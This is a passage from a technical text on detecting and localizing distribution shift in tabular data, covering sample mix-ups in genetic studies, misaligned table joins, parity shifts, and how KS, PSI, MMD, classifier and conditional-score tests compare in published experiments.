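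A recording fault makes a model's inputs differ from the true features. With a slow logger or a bad join, the model has to respond to combinations of values that could not exist in the world. In Hooker and Mentch's second simulation, a forest whose x₂ column is scrambled in deployment will predict badly. Its high score for x₂ is a correct forecast of that damage, although it is misleading about what drives the outcome.

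The same reasoning applies to a complaint in another paper. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) counts it as a defect that a feature's permutation score need not shrink as the feature becomes redundant. If the correlation between a and b rose to nearly 1, the score of a would still be 2. That is far too high as a measure of unique information, but a wrong value of a causes just as much error in a model that adds both readings, however well b could have replaced a.

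### Swapped biological samples

Laboratories often measure the same animals or patients in several ways and then match the results by label. If someone swaps two tubes, each tube still yields a complete set of measurements from a real individual. The DNA data and the gene activity data each look normal, but some rows in the matched data combine two individuals.

*Identification and Correction of Sample Mix-Ups in Expression Genetic Data* (Broman, Keller and colleagues, 2015) describes a severe case in a study of more than 500 mice. The researchers had DNA data for each mouse and measurements of gene activity in up to six tissues. They first suspected a problem when they found 32 mice whose X chromosomes did not match their recorded sex, and several duplicate DNA samples.

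To find the other errors, they used genes whose activity depends strongly on a nearby DNA variant. For each of these genes, they predicted each mouse's variant from the 40 mice with the most similar activity. They then compared each mouse's predictions with every mouse's DNA data. If a DNA sample matched its own label poorly and another mouse's label very well, they assigned it to the other mouse.

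At least 18% of the 554 DNA samples were involved in mix-ups. The team found the correct label for 84 of them but not for another 12, and five were duplicates. Most of the errors were on two of the seven plates that held the samples, where long runs of samples sat one or two positions from the right place, probably because of pipetting mistakes. This closely resembles the slow logger, since a whole group of features had moved down together by one or two rows.

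The team could work out which table was wrong because they had data from several tissues. With only two groups, such as DNA and liver data, an analyst can't tell from a mismatch which one is mislabeled. But if a mouse's DNA doesn't match any of the six tissues, and the tissues match each other, the DNA must carry the wrong label.

Correcting the labels strengthened the results. The number of chromosomes with good evidence of an effect on insulin rose from four to nine, and the number of mice whose coat colour contradicted their DNA fell from 47 to 7. Even so, Broman and colleagues were surprised by how strong the results had been before the correction.

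In the machine example, such errors do less harm in training data than in deployment data. Suppose 18% of the training records contain a and b from the wrong minute. With plenty of data, least squares gives each a weight of 0.82 instead of 1. If the deployment data are correct, this adds only 0.12 to the mean squared error. If the training data are correct and 18% of the deployment records are wrong, the added error is 1.37, about eleven times as much. The deployment errors do more harm because each mismatched record gives someone a prediction based on another individual's data, whereas mismatched training records weaken the relationship that the model learns.

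Other studies suggest that such errors are common, though usually less frequent than in the mouse study. The MixupMapper study of public datasets, cited by Broman and colleagues, found mix-ups in 3% of samples overall and 23% in one dataset. In *Whose sample is it anyway?* (2016), Toker, Feng and colleagues compared the recorded sex of human samples with the activity of three genes, one active only in females and two only in males. They found mismatches in 83 of 4,160 samples (2%), spread across 32 of 70 datasets (46%).

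That 2% is probably an underestimate, because the check cannot detect a swap between two women or two men. According to Grinberg (*Highlight report*, 2015), about half of all mix-ups change the apparent sex when a dataset has similar numbers of men and women, which would put the true rate nearer 4%. That proportion can be lower if neighbouring samples tend to come from the same sex, as they did on the mouse plates. Grinberg also describes a separate survey by Lohr and colleagues, in which 40% of 45 datasets had wrong annotations.

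Some of the mismatches might be typing errors in the recorded sex. Toker and colleagues could test this in one case, because four laboratories had studied brain tissue from the same people. If the recorded sex were wrong, all four should have had mismatches for the same people. Two laboratories had mismatches, but for different people, whose samples were correct at the other laboratories. This points to mixed-up samples.

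*DRAMS*, a paper on software for realigning samples, reports 201 mix-ups in a human brain project, or 12.5% of its data. After realignment, the analysis linked 1.62 times as many DNA positions to biological traits on average. Mix-ups appear to be much rarer in clinical laboratories than in research projects. *Idéfix*, a paper on a method for finding mix-ups in biobanks, cites an average rate of 3% in genomic research and an estimated 0.01% to 0.1% in laboratory diagnostics.

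Mislabeled research samples can affect medicine. *RNA2HLA* checks whether samples come from the same person by comparing immune-system genes that differ between people, and it found wrong labels in two of four published studies. In one of these, healthy volunteers were deliberately infected with paratyphoid bacteria. Six samples were assigned to the wrong participants, and researchers had used two of them to develop a set of genes for diagnosis.

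### Misaligned tables, mismatched pairs and replayed readings

The same fault can occur whenever software combines two tables. Suppose a hospital stores laboratory results in one table and patients' ages and diagnoses in another, and a program joins them by row number. If one table is missing a record, every row after the gap pairs one patient's results with another patient's age and diagnosis. If the gap is equally likely to be anywhere, this affects half the rows on average. Sorting some columns of a spreadsheet without the others misaligns nearly all the rows.

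A join that finds no match often leaves a visible trace, like the zeros in the earlier music streaming example, but a wrong match leaves no gaps or unusual values. It can also be hard to notice if neighbouring rows are similar. When a table is sorted by time and conditions change slowly, shifting one half by one row preserves most of the correlation between the two halves.

Collections of images and captions can fail in the same way. Here C contains the features of the text and S those of the image. If the caption file is shifted by one line relative to the images, each image and caption is still normal, but they are paired incorrectly. Checking the spelling, length or topics of the captions would reveal nothing wrong, and neither would checking the images alone.

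Broman and colleagues recommend checking any two tables whose rows should correspond. The analyst finds columns in one table that are associated with columns in the other, and uses them to measure how well each row of the first table fits every row of the second. Each row should normally fit its own partner best. For example, a caption should normally describe its own image better than it describes other images. The check works only if the tables share enough information. On the machine, s is only weakly related to a and b, so a single minute of readings would not reveal a mismatch.

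An attacker can cause the same kind of shift deliberately. Kulinski and colleagues consider an adversary that replays old readings from one sensor. If the attacker instead controls both a and b and replays them from the same past hour, the two recordings agree with each other, and only their weak link with s is missing. Comparing sensors within the same group is therefore of little use to a defender if one intrusion could compromise them all. At least one sensor should run on separate equipment and depend strongly on what the others measure.

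If the attacker replays every sensor from the same hour, even the full joint distribution of the readings stays the same. The defender then needs information from outside the recording. The defender can make small random adjustments to the machine and check that the readings respond, or search the archive for the same readings, since noisy sensors with several decimal places almost never repeat a long series of values exactly.

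### Parity: when every pair looks normal

Looking at pairs of features doesn't always reveal the broken link, as it did in the examples so far. Suppose a dataset has three yes-or-no features, x, y and z, written as 1 or 0. In the reference data, x and y are independent fair coin tosses, and z is their *exclusive or* (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of the two is 1. The number of ones among the three is always even, so z is also called a parity bit. In the deployment data, all three are independent fair coin tosses.

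| Values of x, y, z | Reference data | Deployment data |
|---|---|---|
| 000, 011, 101, 110 | 1/4 each | 1/8 each |
| 001, 010, 100, 111 | 0 | 1/8 each |

In both datasets, each feature equals 1 with probability one half, and the combinations 00, 01, 10 and 11 each have probability one quarter for any pair of features. No single-feature histogram, pairwise correlation or cross-tabulation of two features can therefore distinguish the datasets, however much data the analyst has.

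The total variation distance is nevertheless 0.5. The two distributions differ most in how often a record has an odd number of ones, which is never in the reference data and half of the time in the deployment data. Someone who sees all three values of a single record can guess its source correctly 75% of the time.

This is a locally preserved correlation shift, because x and y keep their joint distribution and z keeps its own. The same holds if x or y is the separate feature instead of z, so the data are not enough to tell which of the three someone altered. The change is harder to see with more bits. If there are 20 bits and the last is set to make the number of ones even, any 19 columns have the same joint distribution before and after the shift, but the distance between the full distributions is still 0.5.

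This kind of shift can reduce a model's accuracy to chance. Suppose the outcome is the XOR of x and y, and a model reads it from z. The model is always right in the reference data but right only half of the time after the shift. A model that calculates the outcome from x and y is unaffected, as long as those two values are correct.

The block covariance matrix can't represent this case, because all the covariances are zero before and after the shift. The case can't arise when the features are jointly Gaussian, since their pairwise correlations then determine all the dependence between them, but it can arise when each feature is Gaussian on its own. Suppose this is true of t, u and a new sensor v, that v is positive exactly when t and u have the same sign, and that the sizes of the three readings are independent. Every pair of sensors is then independent, but the three together are not.

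In practice, such data can come from a half-fraction experiment, which saves effort by testing only half of the possible combinations. An engineer with three controls, each with two settings, might use the parity rule to set the third control from the other two and run four combinations instead of eight. If operators later use all eight equally often, the settings undergo the shift shown in the table. A model trained on the experiment's data cannot separate the effect of the third control from the joint effect of the other two.

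No one knows how often changes that preserve every pairwise relationship occur outside such designs. The surveys of swapped samples do not help, because their methods detect swaps using pairs of columns that should agree, such as a person's recorded sex and the activity of a particular gene. The way common faults work suggests that such changes are unusual. A delay, swap or bad join breaks every link between two groups at once, so it preserves the pairwise relationships only if no feature in one group was already related to any single feature in the other.

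The parity example also depends on x and y each being 1 in half of the records. If each were 1 in 60% of records, z would have a correlation of about −0.2 with each of them in the reference data. An analyst who compared pairs of columns could then detect the loss of the link, given enough records.

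## Which tests notice which kind

A *two-sample test* compares a sample of reference data with a sample of deployment data. It calculates the *p-value*, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both samples came from the same distribution. If the p-value falls below a chosen level, usually 5%, the test reports a shift.

Tests differ in what they compare. The table shows which events common tests can detect when an analyst has plenty of records and only a few columns of data. The table's last column covers the event in which the three yes-or-no features of the parity example become independent.

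| Test | a reads one unit too high | a and b both arrive one hour late | Parity link disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov or PSI on each feature | yes | no | no |
| Comparison of correlation matrices | no | yes | no |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | yes | yes | yes |
| Logistic regression as a classifier | yes | no | no |
| Random forest as a classifier | yes | yes | yes |

### One feature at a time

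To run the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, an analyst sorts each column of both samples, finds the largest gap between the column's two cumulative distributions and converts that gap into a p-value. Each extra feature adds another chance of a false alarm, so the *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of features. The machine has five features, so a 5% level becomes 1%, and at least one of the five p-values has to fall below that for the test to signal a shift.

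This takes little compute, since sorting n values takes about n log n steps, and it works well for marginal shifts. If sensor a reads one unit too high, the true gap is 0.38, and about 50 independent records from each period are usually enough to detect it.

Feature-wise tests cannot reliably detect a correlation shift, however many records they use. The statistic for each feature depends only on that feature's values, whose distribution has not changed. Each p-value therefore has the same distribution as it would without a shift, and the chance of an alarm stays at or below 5%. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023), a survey of detection methods, describes this as a drawback of feature-wise testing. The next section covers tests that avoid it by comparing each feature's distribution given the values of the others.

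The *population stability index* (PSI), which is common in credit scoring, has the same blind spot. It divides a feature's range into bins and calculates

PSI = the sum over bins of (q_i − p_i) × ln(q_i / p_i),

where p_i and q_i are the shares of reference and deployment records in bin i. This equals KL(p, q) + KL(q, p) for the binned feature. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, describes an alarm threshold of 0.2 as the standard industry setting. For a bell curve, the PSI reaches 0.2 when the mean moves by a little under half a standard deviation.

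A fixed PSI threshold does not adjust for sample size. With ten equally filled bins and a large reference sample, the PSI of a batch of n records averages about 9/n when nothing has changed, because the bin shares vary by chance. For a batch of 50 records, that average is about 0.18. Singh simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data with 14 features and no shift, and counted the days with a PSI alarm.

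| Records per day | Days with a false PSI alarm, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 30 |
| 100 | 29 |
| 150 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 |
| 300 or more | 0 |

Singh recommends the KS test as the default for small batches because it raised false alarms on fewer than one day in 30. That count is hard to reconcile with the method Singh describes, since fourteen independent tests at the 5% level would produce a false alarm on about half the days. The paper's tables also list identical counts with and without the Bonferroni correction, although Singh credits the correction with a large reduction. The PSI result is more convincing because it agrees with the theory.

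According to *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026), single-feature tests dominate production monitoring because they take little compute and are easy to report. An engineer can check a particular system by taking a batch of reference data, shuffling one column that depends strongly on the others, and submitting the result as new data. A system that only checks features one at a time will not detect the change.

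### Correlation matrices

The obvious next step is to compare the correlation of every pair of features between the two samples. A standard method first transforms each correlation r into ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]. For Gaussian data, the transformed value has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) in a sample of size n, whatever the true correlation is, which lets an analyst judge all the differences on the same scale.

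If a and b both arrive one hour late, about 90 independent records from each period give an 80% chance of detecting the lost correlation between a and s, even with a Bonferroni correction for the machine's ten pairs. For a table with 1,000 features, which has about half a million pairs, the number of records needed from each period rises only to about 255. Computing time grows with the square of the number of features but is usually manageable.

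This comparison does not detect an offset or a change of unit, since neither affects any correlation. It can also raise an alarm when the copula is unchanged, as when a software update replaces sensor a's readings with their exponentials. Computing the correlations from ranks instead of raw values prevents such alarms.

Using ranks doesn't help a test detect dependence that produces no correlation. In *DOMIC*, Kang and Seo (2026) simulated changes from independence to several such relations, including one in which y is high when x is either very high or very low. A test that used Spearman's rank correlation found the right time of the change in at most 1.2% of the simulated series, however strong the new relation was.

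Parity is the extreme case, because every pairwise correlation is zero before and after the shift. An analyst could also compare the average products of three features, but 1,000 features have about 166 million triples, and the comparison would still miss a parity bit that depends on three others.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares whole records instead of columns or pairs of columns. It uses a *kernel*, a function that measures how similar two records are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

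k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2h²),

which is 1 for identical records and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth h sets how quickly it falls. With x and x′ from the reference data and y and y′ from the deployment data,

MMD² = average of k(x, x′) + average of k(y, y′) − 2 × average of k(x, y).

MMD² is positive when records resemble others in their own dataset more than those in the other dataset. With the Gaussian kernel, its true value is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so it can in principle detect every kind of shift. To get a p-value, an analyst pools the records, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups, and checks how often these groups differ at least as much as the original datasets.

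The amount of computation grows with the square of the number of records, and the random divisions multiply it further. *Random Fourier features* reduce it by turning each record into a few hundred random cosine values and comparing their averages, so it grows only in proportion to the number of records. In *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) instead divide the data into batches, calculate a distance for each pair of batches and apply a t-test to the results. With 5,000 records in 50 batches of 100, this needs a fiftieth of the kernel evaluations and no random divisions. But in their simulations with 100 features, MMD missed more changes in means and covariances when the batches were smaller.

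MMD's main weakness is data with many features. Suppose all features have variance 1, only a and b are related, and h equals the typical distance between two records. With five features, losing the correlation between a and b produces about 1/15 as much MMD² as a one-unit offset in a, and with 1,000 features, about 1/2,500 as much. With that many features, most of the distance between two records comes from features unrelated to the shift, and the lost correlation affects the kernel only through small second-order terms.

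Theoretical results agree. *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension* (2022) reports that when the number of features grows but the number of records stays fixed, MMD detects only differences in the means and in the total variance. *Interpoint Distance Based Two Sample Tests in High Dimension* (2019) concludes that permutation tests of this type cannot detect differences beyond the marginals. *Two Sample Testing in High Dimension via Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2021) reports that this result applies when features far outnumber records. So in a gene study with thousands of features and a hundred patients, MMD may be no better than the KS test at finding a correlation shift. Parity becomes undetectable with far fewer features. With 20 bits and a typical bandwidth, the true MMD² is below 10⁻³².

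The scale of the columns also affects which shifts a test detects. In Singh's experiments, MMD with default settings almost never detected a shift in age, even one of 20 years. Singh lists no rescaling of the columns, and one column of this census dataset contains values in the hundreds of thousands. Without rescaling, that column would dominate the distances MMD uses, and age would have almost no effect on them.

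### A classifier that separates old data from new

Another approach detects shift by training a classifier to tell reference records from deployment records, then testing it on records held out from training. Barrabés and colleagues train a random forest on 80% of the records, test it on the other 20%, and repeat this five times so that every record is tested once. The test records must be separate because a forest can memorise its training records and tell them apart even when the two distributions are identical.

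The result also estimates the total variation distance. Let A be the set of records that the classifier assigns to the reference data. It is right for a share p(A) of the reference records and a share 1 − q(A) of the deployment records. Balanced accuracy is the average of these two shares, so

2 × balanced accuracy − 1 = p(A) − q(A).

The total variation distance is the largest value this difference can take, so a classifier can underestimate the distance but, apart from chance variation, cannot overestimate it. The table shows the best possible results for four events on the machine.

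| Event | Total variation distance | Best balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| t arrives one hour late | 0 | 50% |
| a and b both arrive one hour late | 0.19 | 60% |
| a arrives one hour late | 0.52 | 76% |
| a reads one unit too high | 0.75 | 88% |

For the offset, a classifier given only sensor a reaches at most 69%. The rest of the 88% comes from the unusual gap between a and b.

How close a real classifier comes to these limits depends on its type. Logistic regression on the raw features learns nothing from a correlation shift. When its weights are all zero, the slope of its loss with respect to each weight is proportional to the difference between that feature's two means. In a correlation shift these differences are all zero, so the loss has its only minimum at zero weights. With plenty of data, the weights therefore stay at zero and the balanced accuracy stays at 50%. The same argument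 applies to parity.

Some linear rules would do better than chance. If a arrives one hour late, calling a record "deployment" whenever a − b exceeds 0.72 is right about 63% of the time. But logistic regression does not find this rule, because it minimises a different loss. Adding the products of all pairs of features as inputs lets logistic regression detect changed correlations. Detecting parity among three features requires products of three features.

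A random forest doesn't need such help when there are few columns. But with 20-bit parity, a tree has to split on all 20 columns before any split becomes useful, and those columns have more than a million combinations of values. Singh's classifier was a logistic regression with an alarm threshold for the AUC, so its low rate of false alarms doesn't show how well it would handle correlation shifts.

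### The Trendyol study

Pullu and colleagues compared these families of tests on a much larger scale, using data from the Turkish e-commerce company Trendyol. They began with 20 public data streams of five types. In each stream, the rule that assigns labels changes three times while the distribution of the features stays the same. They compared the first half of each stream with the second, and each test detected the change in either all the streams of a given type or none of them.

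| Tests | SINE, MIXED | SEA, STAGGER | Random Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel and projection tests, with the label | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| KS on each column, with the label | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Single-feature tests | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The single-feature tests should detect nothing here, and they succeed on the Random Tree streams because of an artefact in the program that generates the data. The other tests succeed because of the label column. Without it, the data have the same distribution before and after each change, so no test could detect the change.

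The KS test probably succeeded on SEA and STAGGER because the new rule changed how common each label was, a marginal shift in the label. SINE and MIXED look like locally preserved correlation shifts, with the features in one group and the label in the other. Pullu and colleagues caution that their experiments do not separate changes in the label's frequency from changes in its link with the features.

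This limits how far the result applies to a deployed model, because true outcomes often arrive late. Pullu and colleagues suggest that the model's own output can replace the label. But a fixed model's output depends only on the features. If the features keep their distribution, the joint distribution of features and output stays the same too, so a test on them cannot detect a change in the true rule. The detection rates for these streams apply only where real outcomes are available.

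The researchers then checked their software on Failing Loudly, an image benchmark that Rabanser and colleagues published in 2019. The tests were worst at detecting adversarial changes, which are small pixel alterations that fool a classifier. On 1,000 small colour photographs, the KS tests on individual pixels detected none of these changes and MMD detected 7%.

The main experiment used a table with 137.5 million rows that feeds Trendyol's live recommendation system. Of its 158 numeric columns, 148 contained only zeros, including those for clicks and items in shopping carts. The researchers kept the other ten and added an artificial label. At first, the label was positive when a collection of products had any visual similarity to the product it was built around. Later, for some rows, it depended on textual similarity instead. They divided the table into 50 buckets of about 2.75 million rows,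 began the change in the thirtieth, and compared each bucket with a fixed reference sample.

The experiments covered four time patterns (sudden, gradual, incremental and recurring), each in a strong and a weak version. The table gives average detection rates for the strong versions and average false-alarm rates for all eight scenarios. The *sliced Wasserstein distance* measures how far values have to move to turn one distribution into the other, averaged over random directions in the data.

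| Test | Strong drift detected | False alarms | Seconds per bucket |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD with random features | 80.4% | 3.2% | 2.7 |
| Sliced Wasserstein distance | 82.7% | 10.0% | 5.5 |
| KS on each column | 100% | 100% | 0.07 |
| KS on random combinations of columns | 100% | 100% | 0.6 |
| Exact MMD on a subsample | 100% | 98.4% | 36 |

The KS test on each column fired for every bucket, with or without drift, because of two columns of identification numbers. One had about 5.9 million distinct values. The test compared the first 10,000 rows of the reference table with the first 20,000 rows of each bucket, and these contained systematically different identifiers. The resulting gap was 0.20, more than three times the gap of 0.06 that the drift produced in the label. The samples did differ, but the alarm was useless for finding the drift. Removing the identifiers or sampling both tables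 in the same way might have fixed the problem, but Pullu and colleagues tried neither.

MMD with random features did better partly because the researchers set its threshold using 29 buckets from before the drift, while most of the others kept default thresholds. Its false alarms (3.2%) all came from one bucket, which exceeded the threshold in every scenario. That bucket's collections were 19% larger on average and its similarity scores were 11–13% lower, so MMD had detected a real change that the researchers had not introduced.

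The strong drift was also easier to find than a pure correlation shift. In fully affected buckets, it raised the expected share of positive labels from 22% to 32%, a marginal shift that a simple count would reveal. The 80.4% therefore does not measure how well the test finds broken links when every column looks normal, and it comes from a single run on a single table. For sudden drift, the test detected 20 of 21 affected buckets (95% confidence interval 77% to 99%).

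In the weak scenarios, the drift changed fewer than 0.6% of all labels. MMD with random features detected none of the affected buckets, and the sliced Wasserstein distance detected 10–17%, hardly more than its rate of false alarms. The weak drift raised the expected share of positive labels from 21.9% to 22.5%. This increase is about four times the random error for samples of this size, so counting positive labels might have detected the drift that MMD missed, unless natural variation between buckets hid the difference. The unusual bucket had also raised MMD's threshold, and a lower threshold might have caught some of the weak drift.

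### Tests aimed at dependence

MMD and classifiers respond to any difference, so their alarms do not distinguish a correlation shift from a marginal one. Two methods from 2026 test the dependence specifically. Both look for a change at an unknown time in a series of records, and an analyst can use them by placing the deployment data after the reference data.

Kang and Seo's method, DOMIC, tests whether the link between two groups of features has changed. It replaces the readings with ranks and calculates a quantity similar to mutual information for the data before and after each possible change point. It then compares the largest difference with the largest differences found in randomly reordered copies of the series. The method suits locally preserved correlation shifts, as long as the analyst knows how to divide the features into the two groups.

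Each simulated series has 600 records, two features and a change in the middle. The next table gives the percentage of series in which each test detected the change and placed it within 30 records of the true time. The fast form of DOMIC uses random features, and the exact form uses the full kernel.

| Change | DOMIC, fast | DOMIC, exact | Rank correlation | Older copula test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
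| Independence to a correlation of 0.35 | 60 | 82 | 65 | 72 |
| Independence to a U-shaped relation | 97 | 98 | 1 | 36 |
| Independence to a t-copula, four degrees of freedom | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Gaussian to Clayton copula, same rank correlation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 34 |

DOMIC clearly helps when variables are uncorrelated but their relation has a strong shape. It does not help with the t-copula from the earlier example of sensors t and u, because joint extremes are so rare that 600 records contain very few of them. With a Clayton copula, where low values depend on each other more strongly than high ones, only the older test, which compares the copulas directly, had some success.

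Like the copula distance of Ma and colleagues, DOMIC also misses a correlation that only reverses its sign.

DOMIC raised an alarm in 3–6% of series, close to the intended 5%, when the two features were independent and only the variance of one changed. The rate rose to 8.5% when the features had a correlation of 0.7 and one feature's scale grew eightfold. Kang and Seo also found that the comparisons depend on the random draws that set the thresholds. In one scenario, DOMIC led a rival kernel method by 5, 16 or 40 percentage points, depending on the draw. The exact form is too slow for long series, since a single scan of 4,800 records would take about 22 hours, compared with 1.5 seconds for the fast form.

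In *Detecting Copula Structural Changes*, Huang and Song (2026) first remove each series' own trends and changes in volatility, then convert what remains into ranks. They multiply smooth waves of the ranks by smooth waves of time and average the products. If the copula is constant, these averages are close to zero and their standardised sum of squares follows a known chi-square distribution, so the test needs no random reordering.

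In one set of simulations, two series of 200 records were linked by a Clayton copula whose rank correlation rose from 0.3 to 0.7 halfway through. The new test detected the change in 94.5% of simulations, while older copula tests detected it in 17–28%. When only one pair among four series became more strongly related, the new test detected the change in 91% of simulations and the older tests in at most 16%.

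It also raised an alarm in every simulation in which the correlation between two series swung repeatedly between positive and negative.

These figures are for a version that chooses the waves from the data. With waves chosen in advance, the test can miss a change. When one pair out of four had a swinging correlation, the test detected it in every simulation with one fixed set of waves but in only 4% with another, no more than the false-alarm rate. Huang and Song also assume that each series keeps the same marginal distribution once its trends and volatility are removed. A sensor that starts to read too high violates this assumption, so an alarm is clear evidence of a changed copula only if the marginals have stayed the same.

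### Shifts in a small part of the data

A shift can also affect very few records, such as those from one clinic in a national database. If 250 unusual records are added to 50,000 ordinary ones, the total variation distance is at most 0.005, so even the best possible classifier has a balanced accuracy of no more than 50.25%. Barrabés and colleagues stop looking for altered features when the estimated distance is 0.02 or less, so their method would miss such a shift.

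Springer and Laio (2026), in *Unsupervised Domain Shift Detection with Interpretable Subspace Attribution*, look for dense clusters of such records instead. They pool the two datasets and find each record's nearest neighbours. If the datasets are the same size and have the same distribution, each neighbour is equally likely to come from either one. A record whose neighbours come mostly from its own dataset gets a high score. The method tries many neighbourhood sizes and keeps the most improbable result for each record. It then removes the highest-scoring records and those around them until high scores are no more common than expected by chance.

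Springer and Laio tested this with 50,000 background records in each dataset and 20 features. They added a small cluster of records, which differed in five of the features, to one dataset. With 100 to 150 added records, the results varied a lot between runs. From about 250, the results were stable, and the method removed about 90% as many records as had been added. In a separate experiment that moved a larger part of the data, the method found nothing when there was no shift.

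For comparison, they trained a neural network to separate the two datasets and examined the 400 records it scored as most typical of the altered one. These included few of the added records. But this tests whether a classifier can find the records responsible for the shift, which is harder than detecting the shift.

They also compared groups of electrocardiograms from healthy people, using 782 features per recording. The groups matched in age and sex but came from different mixtures of three recording devices. The method flagged 3–6% of the recordings in each group, and these came disproportionately from the devices that were more common in that group. Other differences between the recording sites may have contributed.

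The method depends on distances across all the features, as MMD does. Springer and Laio acknowledge that in data with very many features, a weak shift in a few of them may not change the neighbourhoods enough to produce any high scores, and the search then has no starting point.

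## Tracing a shift to particular features

When a test detects a change in the machine's readings, an engineer still has to find out which sensor to inspect. Finding the features that a shift comes from is called *localization*. A test on whole records doesn't identify these features, and tests on single columns help only with marginal shifts.

### The smallest set whose removal restores the match

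In their 2023 paper, Barrabés and colleagues define the answer as

C = the smallest set of features for which D(p_S, q_S) ≤ ε,

where S contains all the features outside C. If sensor a reads one unit too high, deleting its column leaves four columns that match the reference data, so the answer is {a}. Deleting a and b would also restore the match, which is why the definition asks for the smallest set.

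The paper assumes that more features are unaltered than altered. The 2025 paper by Barrabés and colleagues also assumes that unaltered deployment data would match the reference data. If every feature had changed, an analyst couldn't tell a fault from a natural difference between two populations.

Applying the definition directly would mean testing every possible set of features, which takes too long for wide tables. Practical methods therefore score each feature and pick those with the highest scores.

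### Conditional tests

Kulinski and colleagues test whether each feature still has the same relationship to the others. For feature j, the null hypothesis is that q(x_j | x_−j) = p(x_j | x_−j) for every value of x_−j, where x_−j is all the features except j. The looped sensor described earlier keeps its marginal distribution, but its conditional distribution changes.

One way to estimate the conditional distributions is to take a record, find its nearest neighbours in each dataset using all features except j, and use a Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic to compare the two sets of neighbours' values of feature j. This method makes no assumption about the form of the distribution, but it is slow, and with many features even the nearest neighbours can be far away.

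The other way is to fit a model of the joint density to each dataset and compare *score functions*. The score of feature j is the slope of the log density as x_j changes and the other features stay fixed. Since

ln p(x) = ln p(x_j | x_−j) + ln p(x_−j)

and the last term does not contain x_j, the joint density and the conditional density have the same slope. One calculation of the gradient therefore gives the scores of all the features at once. The test statistic is

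γ_j = average of [∂ ln p(x)/∂x_j − ∂ ln q(x)/∂x_j]²

over records from both datasets. To decide how large a value is suspicious, the researchers pool the two datasets, repeatedly draw new pairs of samples from the pool and recalculate the statistic. If any feature exceeds its threshold, they report an attack and name the feature with the largest γ.

For Gaussian data, we can calculate the values that γ approaches in large samples. The table compares these values with the smallest set in the definition above. In the last row, the quantity underlying a actually rises by one unit, and b rises by 0.9 and s by 0.5, as their usual relation to a predicts.

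| Event on the machine | γ for a | γ for b | γ for s | Smallest set to remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a reads one unit too high | 28.7 | 21.6 | 0.13 | a |
| a arrives one hour late | 23.3 | 21.6 | 0.13 | a |
| a and b both arrive one hour late | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.48 | s |
| a arrives one hour late, b two hours late | 22.5 | 22.5 | 0.37 | any two of a, b and s |
| a really rises, b and s follow | 1 | 0 | 0 | a, b and s |

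When only a is faulty, b's value is nearly as high as a's, because a wrong reading of a also changes how b is distributed given a. Picking the largest value still identifies a, but the margin is small enough that chance variation in a small sample could reverse the order. When a and b are late together, both approaches identify s as faulty, although s works perfectly.

The last row reflects two different ideas of what localization is for. *Analysis of Drifting Features* (Hinder, Jakob and Hammer, 2020) uses the example of a closed cylinder of gas, where heating the gas raises its pressure only by raising its temperature. The paper calls a set of features *drift inducing* if the distribution of the other features, given that set, stays the same. Under this definition, temperature alone explains the whole change, whereas the definition by removal requires deleting both columns.

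Hinder and colleagues prove that a feature belongs to every drift-inducing set exactly when its distribution given all the other features has changed. Kulinski and colleagues test for this change, so their test suits real changes that spread from one quantity to others. For a recording fault, it flags too many features. If only feature a arrives late, the smallest drift-inducing set is {a, b, s}, because each of the three now has a different relation to the other two.

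### How well conditional tests work

Kulinski and colleagues simulated networks of 25 sensors with four patterns of links. In half of the runs, they shuffled one sensor's readings. They also varied the mutual information between a central sensor and the rest of the network. For Gaussian data, the other sensors explain about 33% of the central sensor's variance at 0.2 nats and about 2% at 0.01 nats.

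In the table, *precision* is the share of alarms for which the method identified a sensor the researchers had attacked, and *recall* is the share of attacks for which the method raised an alarm and identified the right sensor.

| Mutual information | Score statistic, precision | Score statistic, recall | Nearest neighbours, precision | Nearest neighbours, recall | Single-feature tests, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
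| 0.2 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.00 |

The score statistic worked well even though it used a Gaussian model and the simulated readings clustered at both ends of their range. It took 0.044 seconds per test, compared with 2.2 seconds for the nearest-neighbour method. With the weakest links, the nearest-neighbour method detected more of the attacks, but more than half of its alarms were false.

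A Gaussian model contains only means and covariances, so it can't detect a parity shift. The score statistic also works with more flexible density models, which can represent relations like parity if they have enough data.

Localization was harder when the attacker controlled three sensors and preserved the links among them, producing a locally preserved shift. The researchers gave the method the number of attacked sensors. At 0.2 nats, it found 78–81% of these sensors in three of the network types and 50% in randomly linked networks.

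The method performed worst on real data with natural drift. On household energy records in their original order, the usual thresholds produced an alarm in every run, with or without an attack, because of this drift. Kulinski and colleagues then set the thresholds from contiguous stretches of clean data, which also drift. This raised the thresholds so much that the method detected only 9% of attacks and located 1%. After the researchers shuffled the records in time, which removes the drift, the method detected and located 96%.

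With the energy data in their original order, a more flexible density model detected 63% of attacks but identified the right sensor in only 4% of cases, about the rate expected from guessing among 26 sensors. On daily COVID-19 deaths in ten US states, the adjusted thresholds led to no detections. The simulation results therefore greatly overstate performance on systems whose normal state keeps changing.

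### DataFix: train, remove, repeat

DataFix, the 2023 system of Barrabés and colleagues, uses the random forest described earlier that separates reference records from deployment records. Its localization part, DF-Locate, repeats the following steps:

1. Train the forest and estimate the total variation distance from its accuracy on held-out records.
2. Rank the features by importance, which measures how much the forest's splits on each feature help to separate the two datasets.
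3. Remove the features at the top of the ranking, and start again with the remaining columns.

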